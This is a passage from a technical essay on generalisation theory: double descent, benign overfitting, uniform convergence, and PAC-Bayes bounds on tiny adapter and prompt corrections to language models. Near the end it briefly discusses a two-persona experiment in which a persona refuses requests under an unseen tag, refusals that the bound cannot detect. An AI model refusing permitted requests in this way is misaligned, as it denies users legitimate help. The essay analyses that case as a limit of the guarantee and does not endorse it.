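When there are fewer features than labels, one weight vector usually has the lowest training error, but when features outnumber labels, infinitely many fit perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the shortest of these, which statisticians call the minimum-norm interpolator. This happens because each step adds only multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and the shortest solution is the only one that is a sum of such multiples.

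Take 100 labels, noise of variance 1, a true weight vector of length 1, and independent Gaussian features of variance 1. The expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise has two parts:

| Features | Error from fitting noise | Error from lost signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
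| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The peak comes at 100 features, where exactly one weight vector fits the sample. Among 100 random inputs in 100 dimensions, there is nearly always some direction along which they hardly vary. Fitting the noise along that direction requires enormous weights, which ruin predictions on new inputs. Given more features, the learner can fit the same noise with many small weights.

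This rise and second fall is called double descent. Usually the error also falls at the start, as added features capture more of the target. The table doesn't show that first fall because every row already includes the whole target.

The second fall in error does not always lead to good predictions. With 10,000 equal features, the fit recovers only 1 per cent of the signal, and its total error is about 1.00, the same as for always predicting zero. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that double descent in several older methods comes from the choice of horizontal axis. When the axis counts effective parameters instead, the curve returns to the classical U shape. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that Curth and colleagues' analysis did not cover deep networks.

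### Where the noise goes

Interpolation can predict well when the features have unequal variances. Suppose the learner again has 100 labels, the target depends only on one strong feature of variance 1, and there are 10,000 weak features of variance 0.001 each. The weak features have a combined variance of 10, and they affect the strong feature's weight almost as a penalty of 10 on its size would. The fit therefore recovers about 100/(100 + 10), or 91 per cent, of that weight.

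The weak features fit what the strong one leaves unexplained. Because they outnumber the labels 100 to 1, small weights spread across them can match the noise on every training item. On a new input, these weights multiply unrelated values, so their contributions mostly cancel. If the noise variance and the strong feature's true weight are both 1, the total excess error is about 0.03, even though the learner has fitted every noisy label exactly.

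Changing the features makes the same absorption harmful:

- With 110 weak features instead of 10,000, there is too little room to spread the noise, and the excess error is roughly ten times the noise variance.
- With 10,000 weak features of variance 0.1, their combined variance is 1,000. They absorb the signal along with the noise, and the fit recovers only 9 per cent of the strong feature's weight.
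- If the target depends on a weak feature, the fit recovers about 1 per cent of that feature's weight and treats the rest like noise.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version. Order the variances of the independent directions in the data from largest to smallest, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. After the first k directions, define two effective ranks of the remainder:

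r_k = (Σλᵢ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², with the sums over i > k.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The first k* directions are the strong ones. When k* is small compared with n, the excess error from noise is, up to constants, σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), where σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights, and the second is the error from fitting noise with the remaining directions. In the example, k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so the formula gives 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02. Most of the remaining 0.01 comes from the shrunken weight on the strong feature.

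To keep the signal intact, r₀, the total variance divided by the largest single variance, must be small compared with n. These requirements are hard to meet together, because there must be many weak directions but their total variance must be small. If each variance is half the one before, r_k is 2 for every k, no matter how many features there are. The noise then can't be spread thinly over many directions, so the excess error never falls below a constant multiple of σ².

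The theorem assumes the data are built from independent components. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this assumption fails even for very wide neural networks that behave almost like linear models, so the result does not apply to them directly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that whether interpolation is harmless can also differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, even for well-studied methods.

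### The limits of uniform convergence

Bartlett and colleagues analysed one particular solution directly. A more general approach would be to find a small class that contains whatever training produces and prove uniform convergence over it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this approach can fail even for the smallest such class.

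The first experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the number of training examples, n, increased, a five-layer network's test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43. Its weights also moved further from their starting values, and two published bounds that depend on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

Their proof uses a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is spread over D dimensions, with a total variance of 32. The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per training item, which gives the weights 2nu on the signal and Σyᵢzᵢ on the noise, where zᵢ is the noise part of item i.

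On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the margin. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D is 1,000 times n, so the error rate is well below 1 in 10,000. On a training input, the noise matches its stored copy and adds about 32, for a margin of about 36.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the margin becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier misclassifies every item in the altered sample. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered sample has exactly the same distribution as the original.

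A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction δ of possible samples, the same fraction for every hypothesis. If δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its altered version must both remain after the exclusion. The classifier trained on the first has almost no true risk but an error of 1 on the second, so any uniform bound on the gap between true risk and sample error must be close to 1. Restricting the bound to classifiers that training produces does not help, because this classifier is one of them.

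The norm-based bound fails here for a related reason. The weight vector's length grows as 6√n, so BR/√n stays near 34 regardless of the number of labels. With a training margin of 36, the bound gives an upper limit of about 1.9 on the error.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to separate spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every moved point, although its error on random test points kept falling as they added training data.

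Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) accepted the problem but defended the method in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a predictor close to the learned one, and bound the difference between the two. For linear regression, the surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the label noise removed. The class of surrogates has a small uniform gap, while no class that reliably contains the learned predictor does. They had to weaken the result because of an error in a lemma, and it now needs the same conditions as Bartlett and colleagues' theorem.

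Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead require convergence only over hypotheses with zero training error. The altered sample then causes no problem, because the classifier does not fit it. For linear regression with Gaussian data, they proved that every interpolator with weights of length at most B has a true risk of at most about B²R²/n, the square of BR/√n, where R² is the average squared length of an input. When the conditions for benign overfitting hold, a slightly sharper version of this bound falls to the level of the unavoidable noise as n grows.

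Their result covers all interpolators with short enough weight vectors, which suggests that the length of the weight vector matters more than how training produced it. They did not settle whether the result holds for non-Gaussian data. Nagarajan and Kolter's example, in which the classifier generalises very well, therefore shows a limit of one way of proving that a model generalises.

### Flexible classes with soft preferences

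Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of these phenomena requires a new theory. He attributes them to preference biases, which he calls soft inductive biases. His main example is a high-degree polynomial with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher-degree terms. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but can still use its higher-degree terms to fit pure noise. In his tests, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every sample size.

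He also reproduced the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, an older method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. The Gaussian process fitted every altered label, and its test accuracy fell gradually as the share of altered labels rose. PAC-Bayes bounds can reflect such a preference because they include a penalty for the hypothesis that training selected, whereas Rademacher complexity cannot because it depends on everything the class could fit.

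The preference need not come from gradient descent. Wilson cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network fitted the training data. The test results were competitive with those from ordinary training. Wilson's explanation is that, in a large network, the weight settings that fit and generalise take up far more volume than those that fit but do not generalise.

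Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves the main question open. Classical theorems concern the capacity of a class of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. A function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, so a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. They think that calling the preference for simple functions Occam's razor hides a substantive assumption that such functions tend to be right.

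The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what counts as an explanation. The bounds Wilson relies on hold for any code fixed before seeing the data. If a trained model fits its labels and compresses to few enough bits in that code, its error is low with high probability, whether or not the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that whether such a compressible fit exists depends on the problem. A developer can use the guarantee after training without knowing why a short description worked, but deciding in advance whether 500 labels will be enough requires assuming simplicity. For a correction, this means assuming that the wanted behaviour is simple relative to what the model already does.

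### What labels can reveal about the class

If a corrected model does badly, a developer might want to know whether any other weights would have done better. In *Are all models wrong?*, Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) ask when n labels are enough to establish, without assumptions about the distribution, that every model in a class has some error. Their answer depends on the interpolation capacity N, the largest sample the class can fit perfectly.

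If the class cannot fit the n labels, we can use them to establish that its best true risk is above zero. The lowest training error in the class, multiplied by 0.05, is a valid lower limit on that risk with 95 per cent confidence. If the class can fit any labels on N items, and N is much larger than n², no method can do meaningfully better than a random guess. Any valid method with the same confidence reports a positive lower limit with probability at most 0.05 + n²/(2N), which is 10 per cent for 1,000 labels and a class that can fit ten million items.

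The proof replaces the real distribution with a pool of N items drawn from it. Some model fits the whole pool perfectly, but 1,000 draws from a pool of ten million rarely include the same item twice, so they are almost indistinguishable from draws from the real distribution. When N is between n, the number of draws, and n², the result depends on the class. For some piecewise constant functions, the labels can still be enough to tell that every model is wrong, but for linear functions they are not once N is much larger than n.

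Müller and colleagues note that a held-out sample still makes it easy to estimate the trained model's own error. This estimate cannot show whether the remaining error comes from the limits of the network or from feedback that selected the wrong function.

### Zero training error on a set of corrections

A network that can fit any labels will also fit the intended ones, so zero training error on a set of corrections is no evidence that the corrections constrained it. A developer can check for this by shuffling the labels and training again from the same starting model with the same settings. If the error reaches zero again, the original zero error was uninformative.

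Held-out items are better evidence, provided nobody used them to train or choose the model. If a corrected model makes no mistakes on 300 of them, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on the distribution they came from is below 1 per cent. Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier would almost certainly pass this test, but anyone with its training data could construct inputs that it always gets wrong.

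## PAC-Bayes bounds that measure the correction instead of the model

Testing a corrected model on held-out items uses feedback that could have gone into training, and it does not explain why a small set of corrections was enough. Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds need no held-out items. They add to the training error a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis that training selected, regardless of the size of the class it came from.

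### From a weighted union bound to a code length

The finite-class bound allowed every hypothesis the same chance of a misleading sample, δ/|H|, but the shares need not be equal. Suppose that before anyone collects feedback, we give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δP(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the true risk of h exceeds its empirical risk by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives each hypothesis its own margin. The chance that any hypothesis exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

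true risk ≤ empirical risk + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

We can get such weights from a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The description length L(h) is the number of bits in the codeword for h, and the weights P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) sum to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) then becomes L(h) ln 2, which gives the Occam bound.

If the hypothesis fits every label, the same argument gives a smaller limit on the true risk, (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. Take the learner that can represent all 2^1024 tables on 1,024 inputs, and a code that spends two bits saying how many facts the function uses and the rest picking out the function. With 100 labels and 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

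| Function that fits all 100 labels | Description length, bits | Limit on true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on at most one fact | 7 | 7.8% |
| Depends on at most two facts | 11 | 10.6% |
| Depends on at most three facts | 17 | 14.8% |
| Any other table | 1,026 | vacuous |

All four rows concern the same learner, so VC theory gives them all the same useless guarantee. The Occam bound doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because nearly all of the 2^1024 tables fall in the last row.

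A PAC-Bayes bound extends this to learners that return a distribution Q over hypotheses instead of a single one. The weights P are called the prior. A standard form, which goes back to McAllester's work of 1999, holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

average true risk under Q ≤ average empirical risk under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2n)).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound reduces to the Occam bound apart from a small logarithmic term. If Q spreads evenly over a region that holds a thousandth of the prior's probability, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 10 bits, whether the hypotheses have ten parameters or ten billion. If Wilson is right that good solutions fill more volume in large networks, the divergence would be small.

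### A prior that has already read the internet

The proof requires only that the developer fix the prior before seeing the feedback. The prior can depend on anything else, including trillions of words of other text. A developer can therefore take the pretrained model as given and choose a code that describes only changes to it. The description length is then the number of bits needed to encode the correction, and it doesn't include the original model's billions of weights.

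Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) point out in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that the pretrained model has to be independent of the feedback sample but not of the distribution the sample came from. The model may already be good at the task, which is usually why a short correction is enough.

Earlier work had no such starting point. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more weights than training items, drawing the weights at random from a learned distribution. Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds for language models in 2023. They trained a low-rank adapter inside a small random subspace, so that the trained model compressed well, and bounded its error at predicting text. Later papers by the same group and by Finzi and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents as data and compressed larger models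 by quantisation, rounding each weight to one of a few levels. All of these bounds concern pretraining.

### A reinforcement-learning correction of under a kilobyte

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the idea to a correction. Their base model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and a program checked each answer. Training had three stages:

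- Reinforcement learning trained a teacher, which was the base model plus an ordinary rank-64 adapter.
- A student, the same base model with a far smaller adapter, wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. This is called on-policy distillation.
- The researchers rounded the student's adapter to five levels, about 2.3 bits per number, and compressed the result.

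The student's adapter is a TinyLoRA. It trains only 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices in the model, or 3,984 in total. Fixed random matrices and the main directions of the original weights turn each set of 16 numbers into a full-size change to its matrix. The decoder can regenerate everything except the trained numbers from the base model and a random seed, so only those numbers count towards the description length.

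The teacher's adapter is far too large for a useful bound, but the bound does not depend on how training found the final hypothesis. A developer can search with a large adapter, and the bound's complexity term will depend only on the small final one.

Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because a language model picks its tokens at random and can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Zhu and colleagues rewrite the sampling step. They add a random number from a fixed distribution to each candidate token's score and output the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the usual probabilities. An answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the correction, so Hoeffding's inequality applies once to the prompts and once to the attempts. For n prompts, k attempts per prompt and a correction of C bits, with probability at least 1 − δ,

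true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

The 2 ln C term accounts for specifying the code's length. The researchers used 64 attempts per prompt, which makes the first factor 1.125. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 1, so more attempts cannot replace more prompts.

They tested four domains. The last column of the table shows the penalty their formula gives at 95 per cent confidence. It includes 2.2 points because they measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

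| Domain | Prompts | Correction, bits | Penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL (database queries) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Zhu and colleagues accordingly report bounds 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so the guarantee covers a real improvement. Some of that improvement may be in formatting. The checker gives no credit for a correct general-knowledge answer outside the required box or for a query outside the required tags, and a base model not trained on these conventions will lose points for both.

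The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy, and their corrections were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In programming and general knowledge, over 80 per cent of the adapter's numbers rounded to the same near-zero level, so those corrections were about half as long as the others.

Removing parts of the method made the guarantees much worse. Training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, instead of by distillation, lowered the bound by 15 per cent on average. Distillation gives the student a signal at every token instead of one reward per answer. An ordinary rank-1 adapter on the same base model gave a vacuous bound at every level of rounding. On a base model with half as many parameters, it gave bounds only slightly better than random guessing and below that model's accuracy before any training.

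### What a bit costs in prompts

For a correction of 8,000 bits, which is one kilobyte, the formula with 64 attempts per prompt and δ = 0.05 gives the following penalties, without the 2.2 points for measuring accuracy on a subsample:

- With 456,285 prompts, the penalty is about 9 points.
- With 5,000 prompts, it is about 84 points, so even a student that answered every training prompt correctly would have a guaranteed accuracy of only 16 per cent.

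An ordinary adapter takes many more bits to describe. With 3 million parameters at 2.3 bits each, it takes 6.9 million bits, and the penalty is about 258 points even with 456,285 prompts.

The relevant complexity-to-data ratio is now bits of correction per prompt. Keeping the penalty at 10 points takes roughly 44 prompts per bit, or about 350,000 prompts for the one-kilobyte correction. A developer with 5,000 prompts who wants the same penalty is limited to a correction of about 95 bits.

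The formula uses the number of prompts in the whole dataset, which for mathematics is 456,285, but each training run saw at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps with 64 prompts per step). If those 12,800 had been the whole dataset, the penalty for the mathematics student would have been about 52 points. However, an ordinary held-out test on 4,096 of the unused problems would have certified the student's accuracy to within 2 points without any compression.

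So I wouldn't recommend the bound for checking this particular student. It is useful as an explanation because it quantifies how little room a correction of under a kilobyte has to memorise answers to hundreds of thousands of problems.

Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, and that nobody has shown that corrections to models much larger than 4 billion parameters compress this far without losing accuracy. The theorem also requires the prior to be independent of the feedback. Several of the datasets are public and years older than the February 2026 base model. If pretraining included some of their problems with the answers, the prior was not independent and the theorem does not strictly apply.

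### Shorter corrections for judges and prompts

Lamb and colleagues trained some corrections that are shorter than 95 bits. They adapted five judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe, to four labelled datasets. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In their most compact adapter, all the matrices in a layer share the same few trained numbers. For an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers, one number per layer at 2 bits each takes 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for every layer would add 512 bits, so they use a single 16-bit scale for the whole model, which brings the total to 80 bits.

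On the smallest dataset, with 792 training examples, these compact adapters have certified error rates of 36 to 40 per cent and test error rates of 14 to 20 per cent. On the largest, with 300,567 examples, the certified rates are 17 to 23 per cent, within 2 percentage points of the test error. Ordinary low-rank adapters gave vacuous bounds for every model and dataset. The length of the adapter's description was a much better predictor of the bound's tightness than the size of the judge.

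The researchers also compared their bounds with held-out tests. Setting aside about a tenth of the training data was enough for the held-out test to give the tighter guarantee on the two smallest datasets, and a hundredth was enough on a dataset of 28,984 examples. The compression bound therefore helps most when a developer can't spare that much data.

A correction can be a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) treat the wording of a prompt as the hypothesis and use a language model's probabilities for text as the prior. Akinwande and colleagues had obtained tight bounds this way in 2023, but with thousands of examples. Madras and colleagues had 150 to 300 comments to classify as hate speech or not, so they conditioned the prior on a short hand-written description of the task. Under that prior, the prompt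 "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits to encode. The bound certifies, with 90 per cent confidence, that the prompt's error rate is at most 47 per cent, and its test error was 11 per cent.

A much longer prompt, found by a search that optimised only for accuracy, made fewer errors on the training comments, but it takes about 120 bits to specify and its bound is vacuous. It also did slightly worse on the test set, although the difference was within the margin of error. The 47 per cent figure is too weak to rely on, as Madras and colleagues say, but it does show how much the bound depends on the prior. With no task description, the best prompt they found takes about 64 bits to specify and has a certified error rate of 88 per cent.

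Another way to keep the description short is to limit how much information training takes from the data. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) randomly change a model, compare each candidate with the best one so far on the whole dataset, and tell the search algorithm only which one won. Anyone with the original model, the random seed and the list of winners can rebuild the final model, so b two-way comparisons describe the correction in b bits, however many weights it changes. With 10,000 examples and 150 comparisons, the gap is at most about 7 points at 95 per cent confidence. Labiad and colleagues report that a few hundred model evaluations consistently improved models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

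### Complexity measures that do not follow the parameter count

Quantisation reduces the bits needed to store each parameter, but the total still grows with the number of parameters, so by this measure a larger model always needs more data for the same guarantee. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) presents a code whose length need not grow with the number of parameters.

Their code describes how to retrain the model instead of listing its weights. A student model uses a shared random seed to generate candidate training texts from its own distribution. A teacher model, which trains on real data, picks one candidate so that the chosen text follows the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that text, and the process repeats. The code records only which candidate the teacher picked each time. If the two distributions are nearly the same, almost any candidate will do, and recording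 the choice takes very few bits. In general, the number of bits per choice is approximately the KL divergence between teacher and student. Given the seed and the list of choices, a decoder can rebuild the student exactly without the teacher.

Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion tokens and put the code lengths into a PAC-Bayes bound. The larger models had both better guarantees and better test results. Larger models also needed shorter codes to reach the same loss, even with up to a hundred times as many parameters. When the researchers increased the data along with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter, the code was roughly one bit per parameter, or 0.05 bits per training token, and this figure fell as the models grew.

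The method also detects memorisation. With repeated passes over 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code length grew faster than the loss fell, so the guarantee was best after about one pass.

Qiu and colleagues trained these models from scratch. The student could in principle start from a pretrained model, and the code would then measure only the correction, but they did not test this. Their guarantee covers the student, not the teacher that learned from real data. The code also cannot get shorter when the student forgets something, so it probably still overstates how much the final model contains. Even so, the result removes one common reason for pessimism about large models, the belief that more parameters must mean more complexity.

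Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, reaches a similar conclusion by measuring volume, meaning the share of the prior held by weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, that share falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. Specifying such a setting therefore takes about λ more bits each time ε is halved. If every weight in a model has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network, weights can cancel or substitute for one another, so λ can be much smaller.

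A model with two weights, a and b, shows this. Suppose the prior for each weight is uniform between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², only 0.008 per cent of the settings have a loss below 0.0001, so specifying that region takes 13.6 bits. If the loss is a²b², 5.6 per cent of the settings have a loss that low, because either weight can be large as long as the other is small. Specifying that region takes 4.2 bits. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

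For a Bayesian learner that averages over all weights, the expected excess loss is approximately λ/n when n is large, so λ is another candidate for the "complexity" in the complexity-to-data ratio. However, this large-sample approximation gives no guarantee for a particular set of 500 corrections.

### What a bound on the correction leaves open

A correction that nobody can compress is uncertified, but it may still be more accurate than one with a certificate. Lamb and colleagues adapted a 1-billion-parameter judge to the dataset of 28,984 examples in several ways. An ordinary adapter had a test error of 12 per cent and a vacuous bound. Their compact adapter had a test error of 28 per cent and a certified error rate of 32 per cent. A developer who required a certificate would have chosen the compact adapter, which made more than twice as many mistakes on the test set.

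The bounds also add no penalty for faults that were already in the pretrained model. In the two-persona experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, we can idealise the correction as a choice between "Alice" and "Bob", which takes one bit because they were about equally likely at the start. With 480 prompts, all carrying tag A, the penalty on true accuracy for such prompts is about 6 points, a tighter guarantee than most of those above. Alice's refusals under tag B were already in the pretrained model, so they don't add to the description length. They don't add to the measured error either, because no prompt in the sample carries tag B.

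The guarantee covers only average accuracy, even on the distribution that the feedback came from. A model with a certified accuracy of 90 per cent could fail on a random tenth of requests, or on every request of one kind that makes up a tenth of the total. The bounds also carry penalties of 6 to 11 points, so they cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails on one request in a thousand.

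## How much information a feedback item carries

A correction cannot contain more information about the wanted behaviour than the feedback supplied. Counting the bits in each feedback item therefore gives a minimum size for a correction set, and can show that a set of labels is too small for any training method to work. Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds can certify that a correction works, but they can't show that one will fail.

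### Bits in a label, a reward and a demonstration

The information in a feedback item is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the wanted behaviour. A yes/no label carries at most one bit on average, and it carries a full bit only if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the learner already gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent, the label carries 0.47 bits on average. For any prior probability p of "yes", the average is the binary entropy, h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

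Random mistakes lower the figure further. If a labeller gives the wrong answer with probability q, each label carries at most 1 − h(q) bits. The limit is 0.19 bits when 25 per cent of labels are wrong, 0.03 bits at 40 per cent, and zero at 50 per cent. The same limits apply to a preference between two answers, which is also a yes/no item.

A demonstration can carry far more, because each token is one choice among many. A model's average loss on a text measures how many bits per token the model could not predict. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of low-rank adapters, puts this at about 1 bit per token for typical language-model datasets. A 500-token demonstration therefore carries up to about 500 bits, though many concern wording the developer does not care about.

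A pass/fail reward is worth most when the model succeeds about half the time. An essay on the website Dwarkesh compares it with being shown the right answer:

| Chance that the model gives the right answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

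On average, a reward can never carry more information than the right answer, since anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether an attempt passed. The essay concludes that rewards are the richer signal once the success rate passes one half, but it is comparing two different kinds of quantity. The middle column gives the surprise when the right answer is the one the model favoured, while the last column averages over success and failure.

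### The fewest labels that can identify a target

Suppose the developer wants one of M behaviours, all equally likely before any feedback. Identifying it takes log2 M bits. If each label carries at most C bits, n labels leave at least log2 M − nC bits of uncertainty.

Now let the learner guess the target from the labels, and let δ be the probability that the guess is wrong. Two further facts would remove all the remaining uncertainty. One is whether the guess is right, which takes at most one bit. The other, needed only when the guess is wrong, is which behaviour was the right one, which takes at most log2 M bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + δ log2 M, which is a slightly loose form of Fano's inequality. Combining the two limits gives

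n ≥ ((1 − δ) log2 M − 1) / C.

When M = 2^1000 and δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 899 labels if every label is correct. If 25 per cent are wrong, C is about 0.19 and the minimum rises to about 4,800. If 40 per cent are wrong, it rises to about 31,000. These minimums apply to any algorithm, even one that chooses its own questions.

The bound is for identifying the exact target, so M should count only behaviours that differ in ways that matter. It also assumes that all M are equally likely at the start, which is rarely true of a pretrained model. If pretraining has narrowed the choice to 1,000 equally likely behaviours, identifying the right one takes only about ten bits, and the minimum number of labels at 25 per cent noise falls from about 4,800 to 43. The number of bits a correction needs therefore depends on the starting model, as it did in the PAC-Bayes bounds.

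### Reinforcement learning with a rank-1 adapter

Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, sample an attempt and change the weights to make that attempt more or less likely. The reward affects this change only through a single number, the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. The rest of the change depends only on the model and the text it sampled. A right-or-wrong check therefore supplies at most one bit of information per attempt about what the developer rewards, whatever the size of the model, because later processing cannot add to that information.

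Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model, the smallest that ordinary LoRA allows, has about 3 million trainable parameters. Training only this adapter matched the peak accuracy of training all the weights, within experimental noise. With a different 8-billion-parameter model and a larger, harder set of problems, the learning curves were almost identical for adapters of different ranks and for training all the weights.

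Capacity did matter in supervised fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters at first followed the same learning curve as full training, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. This fits the bit count, since 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would carry up to 10 million bits, about 30 times as many as the rewards.

Thinking Machines Lab notes that the one-bit limit may hold only for policy-gradient methods, because an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations could take in more information from each attempt. A learner could still memorise answers within the limit, since the 320,000 bits amount to 32 per problem, enough to store a short answer to each. An Occam bound for a 320,000-bit correction would be vacuous.

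### Thirteen trained parameters

The rank-1 result shows that training 3 million parameters is enough, but it doesn't establish the minimum. To train far fewer, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, the adapter that Zhu and colleagues used for their bounds, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematics word problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 trained parameters, and to 95 per cent with 120.

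The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used four attempts per problem and three passes over the data, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, of which the adapter could store at most 208.

Part of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. In another table, with baselines taken from earlier work, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, and 13 parameters raise it only to 91.8. The 12-point gap between the two scores for the untrained model suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how problems are presented and how answers are extracted, and a tiny correction could fix a mismatch there. The results on six mathematics benchmarks, after training on harder problems, are better evidence. Average accuracy rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with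 55.2 when all the weights were trained. Thirteen parameters gave about two-thirds of the full improvement, and 196 gave 87 per cent.

Supervised training on GSM8K did much worse than reinforcement learning with the same number of parameters, reaching 83 per cent with 13 and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. They argue that a demonstration does not mark which of its features matter, so the model has to absorb the wording along with the method. With rewards, they argue, features that lead to success add up over many attempts, while irrelevant ones cancel out.

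However, the number of bits in the signal can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues' tiny adapter did better with distillation, which gives a signal at every token, than with rewards alone. But it was trained on the model's own answers, whereas the demonstrations for GSM8K came from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might give different results.

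The starting model also matters greatly. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed smaller corrections. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All their tests were in mathematics.

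### What adapters store

The number of trained parameters is only a rough guide to how much information a correction contains. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured storage directly by training adapters on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained exactly 704 bits, and a model could predict it better than chance only by memorising it. If a trained model could encode the sequence in 300 bits, the adapter had stored the other 404.

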